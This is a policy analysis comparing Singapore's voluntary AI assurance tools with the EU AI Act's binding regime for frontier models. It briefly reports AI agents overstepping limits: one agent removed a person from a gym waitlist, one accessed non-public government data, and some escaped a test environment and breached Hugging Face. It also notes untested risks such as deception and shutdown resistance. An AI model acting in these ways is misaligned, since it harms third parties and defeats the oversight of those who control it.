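# Can Singapore-style voluntary AI testing handle frontier AI risks?

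## What do AI Verify and Singapore's other voluntary tools test?

Singapore has no general AI statute. Its government guides companies through soft law (voluntary guidelines, frameworks and standards) and free software for testing AI systems. Most of this work comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), an agency under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). IMDA's best-known product is AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with software tools. IMDA launched it in 2022 and now develops it through a non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation.

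AI Verify is a tool for AI assurance, the testing, auditing and documentation that give others reason to trust an AI system. Assurance mostly deals with everyday faults, such as a bank's chatbot inventing a fee or a hiring tool marking down older applicants. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, adds catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large-scale harm from, for example, mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure or loss of human control over AI. A test that is very good at finding everyday faults can still be useless for detecting catastrophic risks. Requiring a test by law doesn't make it strong, and companies can run strong tests voluntarily.

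### The Model AI Governance Framework

The Model AI Governance Framework is the oldest part of the system. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* dates the first edition to 23 January 2019 and the second to 21 January 2020. Both editions gave private companies guidance on deploying AI, covering internal responsibilities, how much humans should be involved in a decision, data and model management, and communication with customers.

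An edition for generative AI followed in 2024, with nine dimensions: accountability, security, data, the provenance of content, testing and assurance, the reporting of incidents, trusted development and deployment, research on safety and alignment, and AI for the public good. The dimensions on testing and alignment research matter most for frontier AI, and both go back to a discussion paper that IMDA and the company Aicadium published in June 2023. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023), the discussion paper's conditions for a trusted ecosystem include independent third-party evaluation, and research to ensure that human capacity to control increasingly powerful AI systems "keeps pace". Singapore was therefore considering loss of control as early as 2023, but the 2024 edition offers only what the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* calls "practical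 suggestions that apply as initial steps".

The newest edition covers AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. IMDA released it on 22 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, and added company case studies in May.

### Inside AI Verify

AI Verify turns principles of this kind into a checklist. Its 11 principles are transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being. Each principle breaks down into outcomes the company should reach. Each outcome has one or more processes to carry out, and each process has its own evidence. The web page of the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks, 17 on safety and 14 on security. The 2025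 PDF edition lists 112, with the same numbers for safety and security.

Nearly all of these are process checks, which establish that an organisation has a stated practice and documents to prove it. A technical test measures how the AI system behaves. Only five of the 112 items in the PDF are labelled "technical testing". Two cover fairness, and the other three cover which inputs drive a model's decisions, harmful output, and accuracy when the input is noisy. The evidence for these five is a set of values from a software tool, while the evidence for the other 107 is documents, some of which record tests the company ran itself.

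Two separate toolkits produce the values. The AI Verify toolkit runs inside the company's own systems and tests older kinds of AI, which learn from labelled tables or images to classify or predict. Project Moonshot, which is open source, tests large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. It runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, and red teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke bad output. The Foundation extended the AI Verify framework to generative AI on 29 May 2025, and Moonshot supplies the tests. IMDA's general AI page still states that AI Verify cannot test generative AI, but that now applies only to the original toolkit's technical tests.

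Check 4.4.1, for example, falls under the principle of safety, which the Foundation defines as AI not resulting in harm to humans, particularly physical harm. The outcome is a way to monitor risks continuously, including new ones that appear after deployment. The process is to assign someone who knows the model's downstream use to review the model once it is live. The evidence is a log, register or similar document showing that the company's monitoring covers several points. One is an assessment, before deployment, of whether someone will misuse the model, for example for offensive cyber capabilities or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information. The company then ticks yes, no or not applicable, and can add an explanation.

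AI Verify mentions catastrophic misuse in a bullet point under "evidence", but the check includes no test for it and sets no capability level at which the company should hold the model back. A start-up that held one meeting about the question could therefore tick yes, as could a frontier developer that spent months studying it with biologists.

Check 4.8.1, which applies only to generative AI, treats misuse as a content problem. It lists CBRN information and offensive cyber capabilities alongside child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and its remedies are guardrails, filters and human moderation. Companies provide their policies and mitigation measures as evidence. Under data governance, the Foundation also wants companies to look for CBRN information in their training data and, where appropriate, remove it. These measures are worthwhile, but they reveal little about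 what the model could do for someone who got past the filter.

Checks 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 have the strongest wording. Their evidence includes a plan to halt development or deployment if the system "poses unacceptable risk", but the company decides what risk is unacceptable.

The 14 security checks deal with attacks on the AI system, not with harm the system could do to other people. They cover staff training, threat modelling, suppliers, access controls, logging, incident response, the reporting of vulnerabilities and the safe disposal of models. Some of these matter a good deal at the frontier, because someone who steals a copy of a model can run it without the developer's monitoring.

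The checks do not mention loss of control by name. No safety or security check mentions a model that deceives its testers, copies itself to another computer or resists shutdown. The closest checks are under other principles. Check 10.3.1 has the company define the human's role in overseeing the system, and 9.4.1 calls for a manual on deactivating it, with attention to data security, retention, leakage and users' dependency on the model. Neither mentions that a system might act to prevent its own deactivation.

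IMDA has also mapped AI Verify to foreign frameworks. In a joint crosswalk, the US standards agency NIST (2025) matched check 4.8.1 to ten actions in its generative AI profile and check 4.4.1 to eight. A company can therefore reuse its documents, but the crosswalk adds no tests.

### How extreme risks fell out of the baseline

The tools cover frontier risks thinly, even though the AI Verify Foundation was aware of these risks. In October 2023, its catalogue of LLM evaluations sorted the tests then available into five categories, including "Extreme Risks". That category, taken from a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, covers dangerous capabilities and alignment risks, meaning a model's propensity to use its capabilities harmfully.

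The Foundation found existing tests for hacking, weapons acquisition, autonomous replication, persuasion, and a model's awareness of its own situation. It found none for deception, dual-use science, political strategy, long-horizon planning, AI development, or any of the alignment risks on its list, which included power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. It called the gap between frontier models and the tools for assessing them "a concerning trend" and asked for a global effort to close it.

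Yet the baseline that the same document recommends for every LLM before release covers only bias, factuality, toxicity, robustness and data governance. The Foundation left out extreme risks because it wanted a minimum that would apply to any LLM, whatever its use, and it held that only frontier models need extreme-risk evaluations.

It then derived the baseline from AI Verify's 11 principles. It picked seven as relevant to developing and testing models, then kept those that concern model evaluation and apply to LLMs in general. It dropped explainability because LLMs are largely black boxes, and reproducibility because users sometimes want varied output, as in creative writing. It also dropped human oversight and security because they concern organisations more than models. The five items come from the remaining three principles, which are robustness, fairness and data governance. Safety is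 one of the 11 principles but was not among the seven, and the Foundation gave no specific reason for leaving it out.

The Foundation chose individual tests for their comprehensiveness, ease of implementation and scalability, and warned that it was not endorsing their reliability or validity. One limit is that the recommended test for leaks of personal data works only if the model's training data included the Enron emails, a well-known public dataset. The Foundation accepted that assumption because developers rarely disclose what they train on.

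In 2023 the Foundation wrote that evaluations beyond the baseline "are necessary" for frontier risks. It said every organisation should find out whether its model may pose such risks and, if so, use the latest tools to test for them. But it named no particular tests and set no thresholds, on the ground that the field was still "nascent". Companies therefore had five baseline evaluations they could run right away, but had to work out for themselves how to test for frontier risks. The 2025 checklist refers to CBRN and cyber misuse but doesn't specify a test for either.

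### Testing applications: the Starter Kit and the Sandbox

Singapore's effort has since gone increasingly into applications, the products that companies build on top of models. The argument for this in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is that applications have the most direct impact on citizens. The kit, whose first full version came out in January 2026, is a set of voluntary guidelines. IMDA drew on testing by over 30 companies and on comments from more than 60. It deals with five risks:

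- hallucination and inaccuracy, where the application makes things up or gets them wrong
- bias in decision making
- undesirable content, which may be harmful, illegal or against the company's policy
- data leakage
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs that try to override the application's safeguards.

The organisation first decides which risks are relevant, how much testing they need and what score counts as a pass. It then tests the application as a whole, followed by its components, such as filters or the part that retrieves documents, to find the source of any fault. Finally, it compares the results with the pass mark and decides what to fix. IMDA points to existing benchmarks where it thinks they are good enough, and is building its own for Singaporean facts, law and social sensitivities.

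IMDA sets no common pass mark. Under the kit, each organisation "must determine its own safety threshold or baseline", because a medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry bot.

Changi General Hospital, a major public hospital, worked with the company Guardrails AI to test a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about guidelines on diagnosis, treatment protocols and medication dosing. The test is one of the cases in the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*. The obvious risk for such a chatbot is that it confidently gives a wrong dose. Under the Starter Kit's method, the hospital would first set the share of dosing questions that the chatbot must answer in line with the guidelines. Testers would put questions to the finished application, including some that the guidelines do not cover, to see whether it declines or invents an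 answer. If it did badly, they would test the retrieval part separately to learn whether the chatbot had fetched the wrong passage or misread the right one. The hospital would then decide whether the score was good enough for use on the wards, and test again after launch.

The obstacles to testing tend to be mundane. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), which covers an earlier application at the same hospital, reports that it was hard to get busy specialists to keep checking small improvements. The application's design also limited what testers could see and what anyone could improve afterwards. The lessons included having the system give confidence scores, so that doubtful cases go to a human, and detailed citations, so that reviewers can check its output more easily.

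A hospital can reasonably set its own threshold for a chatbot because it understands its patients and doctors better than IMDA does, and it answers for mistakes. This reasoning is weaker for catastrophic capabilities, because most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the developer, and the developer's tolerance for risk may be a poor guide to theirs. The kit also doesn't measure such capabilities directly. Its category of undesirable content could include instructions for a weapon, but testers record how often and how easily the application produces such text. Determining whether the underlying model could help a determined person build the weapon is harder and requires other tests.

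The Changi case belongs to the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which independent firms test generative and agentic applications that organisations use. The Sandbox follows a pilot that IMDA and the Foundation launched in February 2025 "to help codify emerging norms and best practices", according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025). By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors across 12 geographies, a respectable spread for a voluntary scheme. The latest cohort of 13 included a hiring agent, a legal research tool, an accounting application and a chatbot for children's emotional support. All 13 are products or features with a particular use, and none is a frontier model being tested for how it could be misused.

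### Accredited testers and tests for agents

Accreditation can help a company decide which outside testers to trust. On 18 May 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced an accreditation programme for testing firms. Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* on 14 October that the first five accredited firms were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

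The criteria in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cover technical competence, track record, finances, operational capacity and whether a firm can do what it advertises. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The Foundation says that accreditation applies to a documented scope, does not certify any AI system as safe, and does not cover emergent risks or changes after the assessment. Because the Foundation judges technical competence against guidelines such as the Starter Kit, the scheme covers largely the same risks as the kit. A firm could probably earn accreditation without ever having run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause catastrophic harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack.

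IMDA made two other announcements the same day. One was a Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that the taskforce's more than 20 leaders and experts will work on protecting the telecommunications and media sector from AI-enabled attacks, and should publish guidelines in the first half of 2027.

The other was a second starter kit, for AI agents. Testers using it examine the whole task as well as the agent's final answer. They check which tools the agent used, what information it opened, what it decided, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards held. The kit comes closer to testing for loss of control than anything earlier in the series, because an agent that exceeds its permissions is a small, checkable case of a system escaping its owner's control. IMDA developed the kit in consultation with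 more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the national body for AI evaluation and safety research.

IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, introduced the kit with recent incidents. In one, an agent booking a gym class exploited a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A deployer might well catch this with a careful test. In another, an experimental OpenAI agent accessed non-public information in an Australian government system. Chee also recalls OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had escaped their testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Those agents were still with their developer, so a kit that organisations use before they deploy an agent comes too late for such cases, unless the developer runs such tests on its own experiments.

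## Why do Singapore and technology companies favour voluntary testing?

No company has to use any of these tools. Members of Parliament have repeatedly questioned this voluntary approach since October 2025, and MDDI's written replies are the best record of the government's reasons for it.

### The government's case

In the update to Singapore's national AI strategy, the government undertakes to regulate or legislate "where necessary and effective". In July 2026 Alex Yeo, an MP, cited this line and asked what thresholds would make a high-risk use of AI warrant regulation. MDDI (2026) gave no fixed threshold. It answered on 7 July that the decision depends on how people deploy the technology, what harm may result and whether existing measures deal with that harm.

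MDDI believes existing law already covers much of what is needed. Under the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, employers that use AI tools will have to meet the same fair-employment requirements as other employers, and the police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against scams that rely on AI. MDDI (2025) gave a similar list the previous October, which also included the Personal Data Protection Act, the Broadcasting Act and guidelines for healthcare, finance and the legal sector. When the government sees a gap, it passes narrow laws, such as an amendment to election law against the misuse of digitally generated or manipulated content showing candidates.

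This reasoning works for harms that are already illegal and happen often. The police can count scams, see whether the law is working and ask for more powers if it isn't. There is no such record of catastrophic misuse to learn from, and none of the laws MDDI listed requires a developer to check a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

MDDI also argues that the tests are not ready. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok, the MP Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would make content filters and watermarks mandatory for high-risk tools. Cai also asked how the ministry would audit models for compliance with the Model AI Governance Framework. MDDI (2026) did not describe any audit, but replied that testing standards and technical solutions "are still developing" and that it would update its policies as they mature.

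Immature tests are mainly a reason not to write a particular test or pass mark into law. Such a law could oblige companies to run a bad test for years and give them an excuse to do no more than that. But a government could still require developers to report serious incidents, or to hand over the results of whatever tests they already run, because neither duty depends on the tests being mature.

Guidelines can also be a step towards law. MDDI told Yeo that sector guidelines may not be "for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for future policies. Its examples were the AI risk management guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator, had put out for consultation, and the Ministry of Health's updated guidelines for AI in healthcare. Regulators will probably write better rules if they have first seen how companies try to follow a guideline.

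The economic argument appears more in speeches and articles than in the parliamentary replies. According to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*, Teo sees an urgent need to build trust because people will not use AI they do not trust. On this view, testing helps businesses adopt AI. The government also wants some of the testing business for Singapore. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions plans to pay part of the testers' fees in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, and one of the criteria for this funding will be that the work is done in Singapore.

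Singapore's size also matters, although MDDI does not make this point in its replies. The country deploys far more advanced AI than it builds, so a Singaporean statute would mostly affect the banks, hospitals and start-ups that use foreign models. A foreign developer that disliked the terms could leave this small market without losing much business. This is a fairly strong reason not to expect much from a Singaporean licence for frontier models, but a weaker reason against reporting duties, which would place very little burden on a developer.

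### What would trigger binding rules?

In May 2026 the MP Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn its voluntary framework for AI agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) repeated the framework's main advice, such as getting human approval before an agent takes a high-stakes or irreversible action. It said it would watch how sectors deploy agents and adjust the framework as necessary, but did not say what would lead it to make the framework mandatory.

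Cai raised the issue again in August, asking what standard of care applies to organisations that deploy autonomous agents and whether requirements would become mandatory where the consequences are serious. MDDI (2026) answered the accountability question by citing the framework and referred Cai to the July reply to Yeo on tighter requirements.

So MPs know what the government will weigh, but not how strong the evidence must be before it legislates. Suppose an evaluation showed that a model on sale in Singapore could break into a hospital network unaided. Ministers would have to decide whether the Cybersecurity Act and existing guidance were adequate, and they might well decide quickly. But they have not committed to treating such a result as a reason to legislate, or even to reviewing the law by a certain date. Without a fixed threshold, the government can respond to surprises, but it is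 hard for anyone to argue that the time to legislate has come.

### Who steers the AI Verify Foundation?

Companies have a formal role in Singapore's voluntary testing through the AI Verify Foundation. IMDA wholly owns the foundation, according to the foundation's *About the Foundation*, and companies join by contract as premier or general members. Under the foundation's *Membership Charter*, each premier member appoints one voting representative to a governing committee, while general members get no vote. The committee gives guidance on strategy and the direction of the product roadmap.

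The Foundation lists nine premier members: AWS, Dell, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce. Google builds frontier models, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) lists seven premier members at the launch in June 2023. One of them, Aicadium, which belongs to the state investor Temasek, is no longer a premier member.

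IMDA therefore has one of the committee's nine votes. Six votes can amend the charter, so the companies could do so over IMDA's objection. In practice, IMDA probably has the final say, because it owns the Foundation and the companies have none of the rights that company law gives to a company's members.

Resaro's position is a little awkward because it is both a premier member and one of the first five testing firms that the Foundation accredited. The charter does not list accreditation decisions among the committee's responsibilities, and there is no sign that Resaro had a say in its own accreditation. Still, Resaro can vote on its accreditor's strategy, which a stricter scheme would rule out.

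### Why companies join

The companies mostly cite trust and shared methods. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, from the 2023 launch, Microsoft's president Brad Smith praised the testing framework as a practical resource, and Salesforce expected the open-source tools to create a level playing field. IBM wrote that its own AI governance platform supports the framework.

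Others are more openly commercial. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What Our General Members Say*, one member expects the tools to cut the time and cost of getting to market by helping companies show that they meet a proper design standard. Amdocs, a software company, plans to build the toolkit into its services and likes its alignment with OECD, EU and Singaporean principles. The crosswalk with NIST has the same appeal for a company selling in several countries. Many members, such as Advai, Armilla and BABL AI, sell assessments or assurance themselves, so they have a commercial interest in more companies wanting testing.

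All of these statements are promotional, so they are unlikely to reveal bad motives. The commercial reasons are the most believable because they fit what the companies sell.

There is decent evidence that companies also join to influence the standards. Affinidi, a general member, writes that joining lets it "help shape" testing standards, and premier members can do so formally through their votes. Since MDDI treats guidelines as a source of feedback for later policy, a company that shapes a voluntary test may also shape a future law. That influence could be benign, because engineers at Google or AWS know things about testing that IMDA's staff may not. But the committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise, so outsiders cannot easily check whether anyone has used a vote to keep a demanding test off the roadmap.

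Companies may also favour voluntary testing because they want to avoid binding rules, though the evidence for this is thin. A voluntary scheme is certainly cheaper for a company than one with fines, so the incentive exists. But the members don't argue against legislation in their statements, and some suggest the opposite. Asenion, which works on AI governance, for example, writes of preparing organisations for "existing and upcoming regulations". A company would have reason to join the Foundation whether it hoped to head off a law or expected one and wanted to be ready, so membership alone doesn't show its motive.

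### The selection problem

Whatever the members' motives, a voluntary scheme has trouble reaching the companies that most need testing. A firm can skip testing if it expects a bad result, or test and keep a bad result private. Published cases will therefore tend to come from careful firms with decent products.

In IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World*, an article from early 2026, Lee Gang, chief executive of the AI services company ELGO AI, says that most providers just develop and launch: "Maybe one out of ten even asks how to evaluate properly." This is one executive's impression, not a survey, and ELGO AI has worked with IMDA's testing tools. It also describes neglect more than concealment. Even so, the article concludes from it that AI safety "cannot rely on individual providers doing the right thing voluntarily". IMDA proposes treating assurance as infrastructure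 and building safety in from the start, but providers can decline to use the tools and programmes it describes.

When a company in Singapore publishes no test results, a bank buying its AI hiring tool can't tell whether it hid a bad result or never ran the test. Silence would tell the bank more if it could compare companies' results and treated silence as a bad sign. If ten companies were selling to the bank, the one with the best result would publish it. The bank would then suspect the other nine, so the second-best would publish too, and so on until only the worst stayed silent. Neither condition is very likely to hold in Singapore at the moment. Each organisation sets its own pass mark under IMDA's Starter Kit, and if nine providers in ten never ask about evaluation, silence is normal.

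The Sandbox has a related weakness. Sector regulators may observe the tests unless a participant objects. This probably attracts some companies that would otherwise be too nervous to join, but it also means regulators may miss the most instructive failures, even though feedback to regulators was one of the government's reasons for starting with voluntary measures.

Defenders of the system can reply that buyers and insurers can press suppliers to test even without a statute. A hospital could refuse to buy a chatbot without a report from an accredited tester, and a ministry could put the same condition in its contracts. Lee Gang reports that clients already ask how they can know an evaluation is credible, and that hearing the names of AI Verify and IMDA satisfies them. AsiaOne reports that IMDA's chief executive has encouraged more testing firms to apply for accreditation as demand for independent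 assessments grows. Insurers could require testing as a condition of cover, and AgentSure, another general member, already advertises test evidence rigorous enough for them to underwrite.

Market pressure could work quite well for everyday faults, which hurt the buyer, but buyers have much less reason to pay for tests of catastrophic misuse. A bank wants to know whether its assistant leaks account details, but it has little reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. If it did ask, the frontier developer would have little need to agree, because it has many other customers. A large government buyer could insist on such tests for the public's sake, but that would be a policy decision rather than ordinary market pressure.

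### The government's position in autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, ministers began to speak about frontier AI in much stronger terms. But Singapore supported binding rules only at the international level, and no minister proposed a new legal duty for AI companies at home.

On 17 September Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations cover everything from building aircraft to managing airports, and said AI will eventually need "similar set-ups" (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Airlines can't opt out of aviation rules, so the comparison suggests binding law at some point. But Teo gave no date and proposed no legal duty, and the existing efforts Teo listed were AI Verify, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the model frameworks.

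The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further at the United Nations on 26 September, arguing that it was too late to call for a halt to AI development but that countries should explore all options, including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. This could be a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions, like the one on climate change (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Balakrishnan also suggested a possible body to set common technical standards, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model. A treaty would bind the states that joined it, but there is no text, so its requirements for developers are unknown.

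That same week Singapore joined the EU and about twenty other countries in a declaration on frontier AI led by Finland and Norway. Garekar describes it as a call for binding government oversight of frontier models in place of corporate self-regulation. The declaration was Singapore's clearest support for binding rules in these months, though it imposes no duties on developers. Supporting binding rules abroad while keeping AI Verify voluntary at home is not necessarily inconsistent, because a treaty could reach developers in the United States and China through their own governments, which Singapore cannot do alone.

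On 2 October Teo called AI companies' own safeguards important but insufficient, because malicious users can download an open model and run it without them. CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026) lists content filters, user verification and pre-release testing among these safeguards. *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026) describes a mostly defensive remedy of stronger cybersecurity, human oversight and better testing. The testing would supply evidence for the limits to set on AI systems, but Teo did not say who would set those limits or whether they would be law.

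Four days later Teo told Parliament that Singapore was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, which could lead to binding rules. The next day the MP Alex Yam asked whether AI developers must promptly notify the authorities of incidents. His question arose from the OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government system in June, which OpenAI discovered in August but didn't report to the Australian authorities until weeks later. According to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026), the senior minister of state Tan Kiat How replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" frontier companies taking responsibility, and that organisations in Singapore must protect themselves. He cited no duty on developers to notify the authorities, but said the government would keep reviewing its rules on incident reporting.

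On 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He said that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that governments and businesses using the models also encounter serious failures and near misses. Under the plan, described in AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries and other parties would agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share, then test how to exchange it securely before considering a wider framework. The pilot could collect reports that existing rules miss. But because participation would be voluntary, a developer could still keep an embarrassing incident quiet, so the selection problem would remain.

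Singapore's domestic approach had hardly changed by November. When the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry for checking the identity and mandate of AI agents, the senior minister of state Jasmin Lau supported the aim but did not yet back the registry. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that the government will work with industry, build on emerging standards and assess whether a registry may eventually be needed. Singapore also plans to promote common testing tools for agents across Southeast Asia when it chairs the regional bloc ASEAN in 2027.

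## How does this approach compare with binding law in the EU and Southeast Asia?

Singapore's approach is usually contrasted with the EU's AI Act. The Act's best-known rules cover high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. They are a fair comparison for AI Verify and the Starter Kit, which mostly deal with applications. The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, which is the relevant part for frontier AI, has no equivalent in Singapore.

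The two parts also take effect on different dates. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates. Developers have had to follow these rules since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

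### Which models the EU rules cover

The strictest duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the Act (European Commission online edition), a model is in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning roughly that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

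Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after the developer learns that it will. A company planning a very large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run is finished. The company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

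### What developers must do

Article 55 sets four duties for these models. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

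Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or what result would be too dangerous. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. AI Verify is voluntary in a stronger sense, because a company that doesn't use it has no underlying duty to meet another way.

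The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and China's DeepSeek is not on the list.

The safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, is far closer to a frontier testing regime than anything in AI Verify. Signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each, they define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They then run evaluations, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving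 a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If the risk is unacceptable, they may not go ahead until they have reduced it.

Each company still sets its own risk tiers. In a template by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, the example of an unacceptable tier for cyber offence is a model that can autonomously carry out attacks at a given level of sophistication. The Code doesn't prescribe that wording, so a company could choose a more lenient tier. AI Verify has the same weakness, because it lets each company decide what counts as unacceptable risk. But a signatory to the Code must justify its choice in a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office receives unredacted except where national security laws require redactions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's Safety and Security chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

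### What the AI Office can demand

Under Article 92, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the company's documents are insufficient. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do this. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can get the source code, the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. When it picks experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

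If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can request mitigation under Article 93. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are effectively binding, because Article 101 allows fines for refusing them. It also allows fines for withholding access, giving misleading information or breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

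The Commission plans to use these powers sparingly. Its FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission), calls technical dialogues with companies the "first tool of choice", with formal powers available where dialogue isn't enough.

EU enforcement has so far consisted of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more about their recent safety incidents, including how many there were,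 where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter urging the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government, to ensure full enforcement, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. None of these measures had been reported by late November.

Still, holding these powers in reserve probably matters. Earlier in 2026, before the powers took effect, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was still under pressure to grant access to Claude Mythos. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, quotes a Commission spokesperson promising to "ensure" access, if needed, once the powers began in August. Even with its large market, the EU had to rely on companies' goodwill until then, so Singapore is unlikely to get better terms without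 powers of its own.

The law also adds deadlines for reporting incidents. Under the Code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI took weeks to tell the Australian authorities about its agent's breach of a government system. The same delay after a similar breach of an EU government's system would have missed the Code's deadline.

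Accounts differ on how well reporting worked in July, when OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its models. According to Euronext, EU officials said both companies had briefed the Commission before the incidents became public. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Both accounts could be true if the Commission knew and Parliament didn't.

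### A dangerous result before release

Suppose a developer has signed the Code and trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Three weeks before the planned release, its testers find that the model can break into ordinary company networks with very little help from the user.

In the EU, the Commission should already know the model exists, because the developer had to notify it about the training run. But neither the Act nor the Code sets a deadline for reporting the test result. The result belongs in the Model Report, which is due by the time of release. The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer submits an interim version explaining why the risk is acceptable. If the model had broken into a real company during the test, the five-day deadline for incidents would probably apply instead. If the developer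 shelved the model before release, the AI Office might never receive a Model Report.

The developer must do most of the testing. The Code also calls for it to bring in independent evaluators before release, with limited exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. The AI Office could ask to run its own tests, but its legal authority to do so is less certain before release than after. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer might contest an early demand for access.

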